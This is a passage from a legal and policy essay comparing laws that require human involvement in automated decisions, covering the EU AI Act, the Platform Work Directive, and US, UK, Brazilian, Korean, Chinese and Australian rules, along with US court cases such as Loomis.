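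The reply fits authorisation by law least well, because nobody asks taxpayers whether they accept an automated assessment. A taxpayer who voted against the government and objects to the machine is not helped by the argument that taxpayers accepted it collectively through parliament. The field on the German tax return comes closer to individual acceptance, because a taxpayer who explains an unusual circumstance there can get an official to handle the return. Article 22 does not require every authorising law to offer a similar option.

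A defender of the content claim could instead argue that machine decisions are always wrong to some degree, but that a strong enough need can outweigh the wrong. This fits the strict reading of the contract exception, which allows the employer with 20,000 applications to automate because it has no practical alternative, but not the lender with 60 a day. It fits the Commission's wording much less well, because a bank could then automate a decision that its own staff were able to make. That would make the absence of a human only a minor wrong, and someone with a moral aversion to machine decisions does not see it as minor.

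## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

Two newer EU laws also require human involvement in automated decisions. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The Platform Work Directive, from the same year, protects people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo.

The two laws give humans different roles. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software suspects a driver of fraud. A rule on human oversight requires the company to have someone who monitors the software and can correct or stop it. A right to review lets the driver ask a person to look at her case after the software has blocked her. A duty of human decision forbids the company from blocking her until a person has decided to do so.

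The AI Act mainly requires human oversight, and Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to human review. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make certain decisions.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, managing workers, public benefits, policing and assisting judges. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a bank buys a program to score its customers, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

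The AI Act applies only to AI systems. To count as one, a system must infer from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A filter that rejects every job applicant with less than three years' experience only follows a rule that a person wrote, so it probably falls outside the Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to it.

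Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation", and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. A provider can show a loan officer how uncertain a score is, for example, though this will not make her immune to the bias.

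According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers of Annex III systems must also inform the people the decisions concern, even if the system only assists a human decision-maker.

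These duties overlap with the regulators' test for meaningful human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, which also covers competence and authority. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 generally requires an overseer to consider each case, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A bank could assign one trained employee to oversee a program that decides thousands of applications.

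Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, so a safer system may need less of it. Someone with a moral aversion to machine decisions would still want a human to decide on her loan, however safe the program was. A court could read some of that aversion into the article because fundamental rights include human dignity, but as written, oversight is a way to manage risk.

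### Face recognition, crime prediction and court rulings

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14(5) of the AI Act prohibits the deployer from acting on any match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a football club uses such a system to keep out banned supporters, and it wrongly flags 50 people in one season. A single checker who wrongly confirms one false match in ten would turn away five innocent people. If two checkers must both confirm a match and their mistakes are independent, they would turn away one innocent person every two seasons on average. They would also miss more genuine matches, because if each recognises 95 of 100 banned supporters, both would recognise only about 90.

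The word "separately" matters because if the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the club still turns away five innocent people. Even separate checks help less if a strong resemblance fools both checkers.

EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm. When police use a system to search recorded footage, Article 26 bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

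Article 5 lists the practices the Act bans outright, including using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. The Act's preamble names characteristics that cannot justify such a prediction on their own, such as nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

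In Article 5, "solely" refers to the evidence behind a prediction, whereas in Article 22 it refers to the lack of human involvement in a decision. A bank can therefore rely on a credit score under Article 22 if an employee genuinely considers the application, but a police officer's careful study doesn't make a prediction lawful under Article 5 if profiling is the only evidence. According to the preamble, people should be judged on their actual behaviour. This is mainly an objection to judging people by statistics, although the ban covers only AI.

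The AI Act comes closer to moral aversion in its text on courts. Recital 61 allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, because the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The recital does not make this depend on a machine's accuracy. The French senators who defended "essentially human" judicial decisions in 1977 had a similar view. But recitals are not binding, and the Act's articles contain no general ban on automated judgments. They classify systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk.

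### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

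The article does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer weighs a credit score against other facts and refuses the loan, the applicant can still ask how the score affected the result. The GDPR may not help her. Mike reports that Metikoš and Ausloos found that national courts disagree about whether the GDPR's right to information about a program's logic applies only to decisions that Article 22 covers.

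Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that Article 86 therefore adds little meaningful protection. It points out that the SCHUFA judgment extended Article 22 of the GDPR, and with it the right to an explanation, to some partly automated decisions. This argument is persuasive for a bank that nearly always follows the score, but less so for one whose employees often depart from it, because the judgment covers only scores on which the lender draws strongly.

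BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, wants explanations that enable people to challenge decisions. Mike describes a Swedish case in which an explanation fell short of this. In 2022 Sweden's data protection authority fined the payments company Klarna, whose privacy notice listed the types of data used in credit decisions but not the circumstances that always led to a refusal. An applicant who learns only that a bank used "financial information" cannot tell whether the bank made a mistake. Mike would apply the same standard to high-risk credit scoring under the AI Act.

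Article 86 does not require anyone to reconsider the decision, however good the explanation is. An applicant who finds a mistake must rely on another law to get it corrected.

### When the AI Act's rules apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force a week earlier and postponed them. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2025 alongside the changes to the GDPR, but lawmakers adopted the AI amendments first, on 8 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

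| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Article 5, ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who worked with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The people a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system will still need competence and training under Article 26.

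If a system was on the market before the relevant start date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The omnibus extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. A software company that sells one bank a scoring program in November 2027 could therefore sell the unchanged program to other banks for years without meeting Article 14. A credit-scoring system may lose the exemption if retraining it on new data counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

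It is unclear whether Article 86 has much effect yet. The omnibus did not postpone it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its start date. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk before then, and that its existing program is exempt until redesigned. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers chose not to delay Article 86.

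### Human decisions about platform workers' accounts

The Platform Work Directive contains the clearest requirement in EU law that a human make certain decisions. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account, or any other decision that causes the worker equivalent harm. The rule protects the self-employed as well as employees. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for contracts, consent or authorising laws.

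The duty would have changed the dispute about Uber's temporary suspensions, which an Amsterdam court did not consider serious enough for Article 22. Under the directive, a platform needs a human decision even for a brief suspension. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver is drunk, the software may not suspend the driver by itself, so the platform needs an employee on duty who can.

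The directive also requires oversight and gives workers a right to review. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions made or supported by their systems affect workers. They must employ enough competent people to do this, give them the authority to override automated decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. The AI Act's articles on oversight do not include this protection. Such protection would have helped the Polish counsellors who were afraid to correct a program's profiles of jobseekers.

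A platform that restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must give a reasoned reply within two weeks, about half the time the GDPR normally allows.

The directive does not define what it means for a human to take a decision. Courts would probably draw on the case law on Article 22 of the GDPR, since the duty would be pointless if a person could simply approve whatever the system decided.

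The content of this rule matches moral aversion better than Article 22 does. A platform cannot avoid it by proving that its software is accurate, and a worker cannot waive it. But labour laws often forbid workers to waive their rights anyway, because employers could pressure them to agree. The duty covers only harmful decisions, so software may still assign rides and set pay, subject to the directive's other rules, even though these decisions also judge workers and affect their income. The rule therefore fits a concern about people suddenly losing their livelihoods at least as well as it fits an objection to machines as such.

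Few workers can rely on the directive yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose it into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed it, and that unions warned that some countries planned to weaken their existing labour laws. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the only countries with the necessary laws. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists with them.

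About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its own. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that in Germany, the chamber that represents the federal states had to ask the government to present a bill before the deadline. It focuses on couriers who deliver for a platform but work for a subcontractor. The platform's software may block such a courier without her legal employer having any control over it. The directive requires member states to give people who work through intermediaries the same level of protection.

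Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. A directive binds states, not companies, so a driver in a country that has not transposed the Platform Work Directive into national law generally cannot enforce it against a platform. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Beyond that, she still depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly throughout the EU.

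### Whether oversight can leave a person with weaker rights

The legal scholar Sarra has argued that a company that complies with a duty of human oversight may take its decisions outside Article 22 and leave people with weaker rights. The AI Act requires companies to assign humans to oversee high-risk systems, and a company could point to those humans as proof that its decisions are not solely automated.

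Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act and, after the SCHUFA judgment, often a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose an online lender's program refuses 300 applications a day. A trained risk officer watches the refusal rate and can stop the program or reverse any result. She opens 15 of the refused applications each day, and nobody looks at the other 285. The lender could plausibly meet the AI Act's oversight requirements this way.

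If the risk officer's presence made all 300 refusals human decisions, the lender would no longer need one of the exceptions in Article 22. The 285 applicants whose applications nobody had considered would lose their rights under Article 22(3), including the right to contest the decision. A law meant to protect them from AI would have removed one of their main protections, and they would have stronger rights under the GDPR if the lender employed no risk officer.

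Mike concludes from Sarra's work that human involvement should count only if someone intervenes in the individual decision and can change its outcome. By this standard, the 285 refusals remain solely automated because the officer did not consider them, even though she could have reversed any of them. The 15 cases she opened may count as human decisions, depending on how she reviewed them.

This answer fits the wording of both laws. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override an output, even if they never do. Whether a decision falls under Article 22 depends on whether a person with genuine authority actually intervenes, according to a lawyer's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. The AI Act also provides that it does not affect the GDPR, as the text from Osborne Clarke shows, so a lender cannot argue that the AI Act's idea of oversight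 has replaced the GDPR's idea of a human decision. But this provision does not settle what "solely" means, so this answer still depends on courts reading Article 22 strictly.

Part of the problem remains even if they do. Suppose the lender goes further and has a loan officer genuinely decide every application with the score in front of her. Article 22 then no longer applies on any reading. If the officer refuses an applicant because he missed two payments, the article gives him no right to explain that he was in hospital. If a rival bank's program refused him under the contract exception, he could explain this and demand that a person reconsider.

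The first applicant is worse off if the right is meant to correct mistakes, because loan officers make mistakes too. But if it is meant to ensure that a human decides, she already has what the second applicant must ask for. Sarra's proposed standard cannot resolve this, because Article 22 grants the right to contest a decision only when a machine made it.

EU lawmakers have dealt with this problem for consumer loans. A 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing. They can ask for an explanation, express their point of view and request a review, even if a loan officer made the decision using a score.

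Other people affected by partly automated decisions have no such general right. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, studied public decisions about migration, asylum and mobility and argues that the legal categories "solely automated" and "high-risk" do not capture systems that assist human decision-makers. A job applicant is in a similar position if a recruiter genuinely considers a program's ranking before rejecting her. Once Article 86 takes full effect, she will be able to ask what part the ranking played, but neither the AI Act nor Article 22 will entitle her to have the recruiter reconsider the decision.

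## How other countries write the rule

Laws outside the EU differ on how much a machine must contribute to a decision and how serious the decision must be for the rule to apply, and on what the affected person can demand. California bars employers from firing someone solely on a program's recommendation. Australia only requires organisations to mention their automated decisions in a privacy policy.

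### Bans on relying on software alone

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The act (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026) forbids an employer to "rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision, using the system's data or other information such as personnel files, work samples and interviews with witnesses. If the human cannot corroborate the decision, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

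Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes a day. If a manager finds that she spent this time training new colleagues, the recommendation is misleading and the employer must disregard it. If her supervisor's notes confirm that she kept leaving her station for no reason, the employer may dismiss her. It must then tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a human corroborated the recommendation, and whom she can contact. She can ask for a description of the data the software used about her, but the act gives her no right to a second review.

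The manager could also only confirm the 40 minutes in the scanner's log. The act seems to permit this, although this check would show only that the software had read the log correctly. The act also does not specify how much training or time the manager needs. It is stricter about proof. Once the authorities show that an employer used a system to discipline someone, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

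The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. The March version also covered deactivation, the closing of a worker's account on a platform, according to an analysis by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, *SB 947* (2026). The final ban mentions only the discipline and termination of employees, though a clause on the burden of proof still refers to deactivation. California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the act probably does not protect a driver whose account Uber's software closes. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make that decision.

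The state's labour federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a predecessor in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said in a statement published in MLex's *Calif. legislature approves No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) that workers had no safeguards against harm. He added that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", a reason that does not depend on how often the software is wrong.

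The act fits a concern about bargaining power better than a moral aversion to machine decisions. A union can waive the act in a collective agreement, provided the agreement also protects workers from algorithmic management. Someone who thinks no machine should dismiss her may not accept her union's consent in place of her own.

Some US states have gone further with health insurance. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law bars the companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to refuse them "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review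 each such denial individually, using independent medical judgment.

Suppose a doctor in California requests 20 days of rehabilitation for a patient, and the insurer's program predicts that she needs only 14. The program may approve all 20 days by itself, but only a clinician who has considered her case may cut the stay to 14. This rule applies even if the insurer proves that the program predicts recovery better than the insurer's doctors do.

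California had already reserved these refusals for qualified clinicians before it legislated on AI. An insurance clerk may not make them either, so the rule is not directed at machines as such, though it looks like a strong expression of moral aversion. Newsom signed two related laws on the same day as SB 947, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). One protects clinicians' independent judgment when they work with AI tools, and the other bars lawyers from handing core legal work to AI. Like the rule on refusals, these laws protect professional judgment, which most humans also lack.

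### Opting out or appealing in California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations cover more kinds of decision than SB 947, but businesses can avoid them more easily. From 1 January 2027 they apply to decisions to provide or deny someone financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They bind only companies that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The underlying privacy act also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so many bank loans will fall outside the rules.

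The regulations apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology does this when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A reviewer's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The European regulators' test is very similar.

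If a large California landlord's own program rejects a rental application and no employee considers it, the landlord must have told the applicant about the program in advance. The landlord must also either have let her opt out in favour of another process or let her appeal to a person who can overturn the rejection. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) notes that the right to opt out is limited where a business provides an appeal, so the landlord chooses which of the two to offer. An applicant with a moral aversion to machine decisions would want to opt out, but she may get only the appeal.

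Under California's rule, employers and colleges need not offer either if they use a program solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform, and if the program works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Article 22 of the GDPR has no comparable exemption. A job applicant in California therefore loses her right to object once the program is good enough, even if she objects for reasons other than its quality.

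The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) set out a wider rule, which also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human's decision. In February 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) argued that the agency was exceeding its powers and should limit the opt-out to decisions without human involvement. The agency published a narrower definition in May, and its board adopted the regulations in July, giving business most of what it had asked for on this point. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* attributes the changes to public comments and further consideration, but doesn't establish which comments were decisive.

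Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the wider trigger. It applies to a program whose output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law covers the same five fields as California's regulations, plus insurance and essential government services. A rejected tenant can therefore have rights even if a leasing agent made the decision after seeing the program's score, whereas Article 22 gives a European applicant no right to a review in that situation.

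Within 30 days, the landlord must tell the tenant what role the program played and how to exercise her rights. She can ask how to have wrong data corrected, and she can request human review and reconsideration. The reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not "default to the system output".

However, the landlord owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) listed factors for deciding this, such as the harm to the person, the cost of the review and the size of the company. The draft presumed a review reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

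Two of the department's examples show how much a review may vary. In one, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its program counted violations of the rental agreement for which investigators had already cleared her. The program never had that information, so the reviewer must consider her evidence. In the other, a shop's program rejects a customer's application for a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the program worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but need not look at the underlying evidence. Under the European guidelines, this review would not count as human intervention, because the reviewer must consider any information the customer adds.

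The law also has gaps that would matter to platform workers. It excludes technology used for fraud prevention, and it covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. If a ride-hailing company's software suspended a self-employed driver in Denver for suspected fraud, she would probably have no right to a review. The Dutch regulator fined Uber partly for suspensions of that kind.

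Businesses and the department have since argued about how to tell whether a program influenced a decision. The department's October draft presumes that it did if the program's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the output was consistent with the final decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation and discourages human review. If a leasing agent studied 100 applications independently and reached the same result as the program in 90 of them, the presumption would apply to all 90, even if the program had influenced none.

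Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But the landlord can rebut the presumption by showing that the agent independently reviewed substantial information, so the presumption mainly makes landlords keep records. That seems fair, because the tenant cannot find out how the agent reached her view. Crenshaw's claim that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override a decision is less convincing, because it leaves out the duties to consider evidence and not to default to the output.

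Other commentators, including Kerry Thornhill, the consumer group EPIC and two of EPIC's allies, wanted stronger rules. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill argued that people cannot use a right to review unless they can identify the grounds for the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. The rules were still a draft when the department held a hearing on 26 October, and the law requires the attorney general to adopt final rules by 1 January.

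Colorado's law replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists what lawmakers dropped, including impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. According to the National Law Review, the president had criticised the earlier act as excessive regulation in an executive order, the AI company xAI had sued over it, and a federal court had suspended its enforcement in April 2026. The new law removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the lawsuit. The earlier act also provided for human review on appeal where technically feasible, and the new law keeps that idea.

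### Review, refusal and disclosure elsewhere

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British banks have been able to let a program refuse loans without relying on any of Article 22's three exceptions. The bank must tell the applicant about the decision, and it must still let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means.

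Since September 2023, a business in Quebec has had to tell people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated processing, however minor the decision. On request, it must disclose the data it used and its main reasons for the decision. It must also let the person submit observations to an employee in a position to review the decision, though the provision doesn't expressly require the employee to review it.

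Brazil dropped the requirement for human review from its rule. Its data protection act of 2018 originally let people ask a "natural person" to review solely automated decisions that affected their interests, such as credit profiles. A presidential measure deleted those words in December 2018, before the act took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore human review, leaving the details to the data protection authority, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause. He argued in his veto message that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would affect credit risk analysis, the supply of credit and inflation. Brazilians can still demand a review, but a company may use another program to conduct it.

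In South Korea and China, people can refuse certain automated decisions. Since March 2024, South Koreans have been able to reject a decision by a fully automated system if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or have a human reconsider it, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. The right to refuse does not apply if the organisation relied on consent, a contract or a law, though the person can still ask for an explanation. A separate statute lets public authorities make fully automated decisions where a law provides for it, but not where they have discretion.

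Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major influence on their rights and interests. They can also refuse to have such decisions made solely by automated means. The article lists no exceptions for consent or contracts, so the right as written is broader than South Korea's. But the article does not specify what a bank must do for a loan applicant who refuses, and the bank might argue that it can decline to serve her.

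Australia's rule, which starts on 10 December 2026, requires organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their programs use and the kinds of decisions involved. It gives people no right to refuse an automated decision or have it reviewed. The rule covers programs that use personal information to make decisions likely to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision, so a program that produces a credit score for a loan officer to consider can count. A rejected applicant could learn from the policy that the bank uses programs for loans, but not what a program contributed to her rejection.

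| Law | How much automation triggers it | Decisions covered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 947 | Sole or primary reliance | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Ban on sole reliance; human corroboration of primary reliance |
| California, SB 1120 | Any automated refusal | Refusal of care as medically unnecessary | A clinician must decide |
| California, privacy regulations | Human decision replaced or substantially replaced | Finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare | Opt-out or human appeal |
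| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Material influence | The same five fields, insurance, essential government services | Human review if commercially reasonable |
| United Kingdom | No meaningful human involvement | Legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention; ban mainly for sensitive data |
| Quebec | Exclusively automated | Any decision about a person | Reasons; a chance to submit observations to an employee |
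| Brazil | Solely automated | Decisions affecting a person's interests | Review, not necessarily by a human |
| South Korea | Completely automated | Significant effects on rights or duties | Refusal, with exceptions; explanation |
| China | Solely automated, for refusal | Major influence on rights and interests | Refusal; explanation |
| Australia | Program decides or contributes substantially | Significant effects on rights or interests | Description in a privacy policy |

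Laws that cover partly automated decisions often provide weak remedies. Australia and Colorado both cover programs that only assist a human, but Australia requires only disclosure and Colorado lets companies cite cost as an excuse. Lawmakers may have found it easier to regulate many decisions because they demanded less of the organisations that make them. The insurance laws are an exception because they combine this wide coverage with a ban, but they apply to only one kind of decision.

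### What US courts have done without a general right

The US Constitution contains no right to a human decision, and no federal statute creates a general one. People who object to an automated decision have had to rely on older rights, mainly the right to due process, which requires the state to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property.

The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit more crimes. The scores were high, and the judge mentioned them when sending Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores because the company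 kept its method secret, that using scores based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the program improperly considered his sex.

The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and reports containing the scores must warn of their limitations, including that the method is secret and that the scores rely on group data. The court acknowledged that there would be due process problems if a score were the deciding factor in a sentence.

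This comes close to a ban on solely automated sentencing, but the safeguard is weak. A criminal file nearly always contains other reasons for a prison sentence, so a judge swayed by the score can cite those. The French rule for courts is much stricter, barring even partial reliance on such profiles. The court's worry about group data would also apply to a probation officer who calculated the same score by hand.

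Later cases about public bodies depended on error, secrecy and procedure. In 2017 a federal court in Texas considered a program that rated teachers in Houston by their pupils' test results. The school district used the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss, but teachers could not check them because the software company treated its method as a trade secret. The court rejected the teachers' claim that using the ratings was irrational but let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the district later settled. The procedural claim could go ahead because nobody could verify the ratings, so it might have failed if the program had been fully disclosed.

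Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed. The state then gave the task to an algorithm, and some patients lost many hours of care. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld an order suspending the algorithm because the state had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. The court's reasoning would have let the state use the algorithm after following the correct procedure, even though patients had lost a human decision-maker as well as hours of care.

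Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud, for a time without any human involvement. The state reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. They complained that the state had taken their money without proper notice or a hearing, which a careless human official could also have done.

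Due process binds only the state, so people refused by a company need another basis for a claim. In 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let patients and their families continue part of a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, which they accused of using a program to end care early after hospital stays. The insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could sue for breach of contract. This claim would not be available against a company that had made no such promise.

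### Moral attitudes, legal tradition and economic interest

Differences between countries' laws may not reflect differences in how strongly their people object to machine decisions. In Brazil, a measure removed the human reviewer only four months after the original act, and Brazilians are unlikely to have lost a moral aversion in that time. The stated reasons for the veto that followed were economic. In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill that included a right to human review for high-risk systems, which also suggests that the earlier deletion did not reflect a settled national view.

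California is a similar test because the same public lives under several rules. An employer may not dismiss someone solely on a program's recommendation, but it may reject a job application that way if the program works well and does not discriminate. The influence of organised interests explains this difference at least as well as a possible feeling that losing a job is worse than not getting one. Unions, which mainly represent people who already have jobs, sponsored the rule on dismissal, and employers had more success in narrowing the privacy regulations.

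Economic interest also helps explain the pressure on Colorado's first AI act and the British reform, which the government presented partly as a way to promote innovation and growth. Lawmakers may still share the moral aversion to automated decisions but give way when the cost seems too high. In that case, the claim that these rules originate in moral aversion would be partly true even where the resulting rule is weak.

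Legal tradition explains some differences that economic interest does not. Since the 1970s, American credit law has entitled rejected applicants to reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. It also lets people dispute errors in their credit reports. A legal system that already protects people against error, secrecy and discrimination has less need for a special rule for machines. South Korea and Germany let authorities automate decisions that involve no discretion more readily than those that require judgment. This distinction comes from administrative law, but it may also contain the moral idea that only a person can properly exercise public discretion.

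Similar wording in two countries' laws is weak evidence that they share attitudes. Brazil and South Korea drew on European models, and Britain inherited the text of the GDPR. A country may copy a rule because it wants to trade with the EU or because its officials need a tested draft. China's right to refuse has fewer written exceptions than Article 22, though how much a right protects people also depends on who can enforce it. The fewer exceptions don't show that Chinese lawmakers feel more moral aversion than European ones did.

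The insurance laws and *Loomis* are better evidence of a common moral concern, because they arose in a legal tradition with no general rule on automated decisions. American lawmakers and judges still required a person to decide on medical care and prison. But the laws and the ruling also require attention to the individual patient or defendant, which a careless doctor or judge could fail to give.

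## The arguments for a right to a human decision and the objections

California lets an insurer refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a clinician makes that decision, and Wisconsin forbids judges to let a risk score determine a prison sentence. Both rules make sense if clinicians and judges make fewer mistakes than programs, but that defence fails once programs make fewer. Legal scholars and philosophers have therefore looked for a reason to require human decisions that would hold even if programs were more accurate.

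Cox (2026) calls the two sides of this debate "humanists" and "machinists". Machinists rely on what Cox calls the Better Decision Argument. They accept the principles humanists cite but argue that these support only a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. To answer this argument, a humanist has to identify something a person loses even when the machine decides well.

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) gives the most detailed critique of the humanist position. Huq considers only government decisions made with machine learning, because the case for such a right is strongest when a state can jail people or cut off their income. People already design and train every program, so Huq interprets the right as requiring a human to act after the program has classified someone.

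Huq examines four possible grounds for the right and rejects them all. Accuracy is the easiest to dismiss. One American study of people arrested for domestic violence estimated that reoffending among those released would fall from 20% to 10% if a program instead of judges chose whom to release. Some researchers doubt that anyone can predict whether a particular person will be violent, but that doubt also applies to judges.

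### Dignity

Appeals to dignity run through the history of Article 22. In its simplest form, the argument is:

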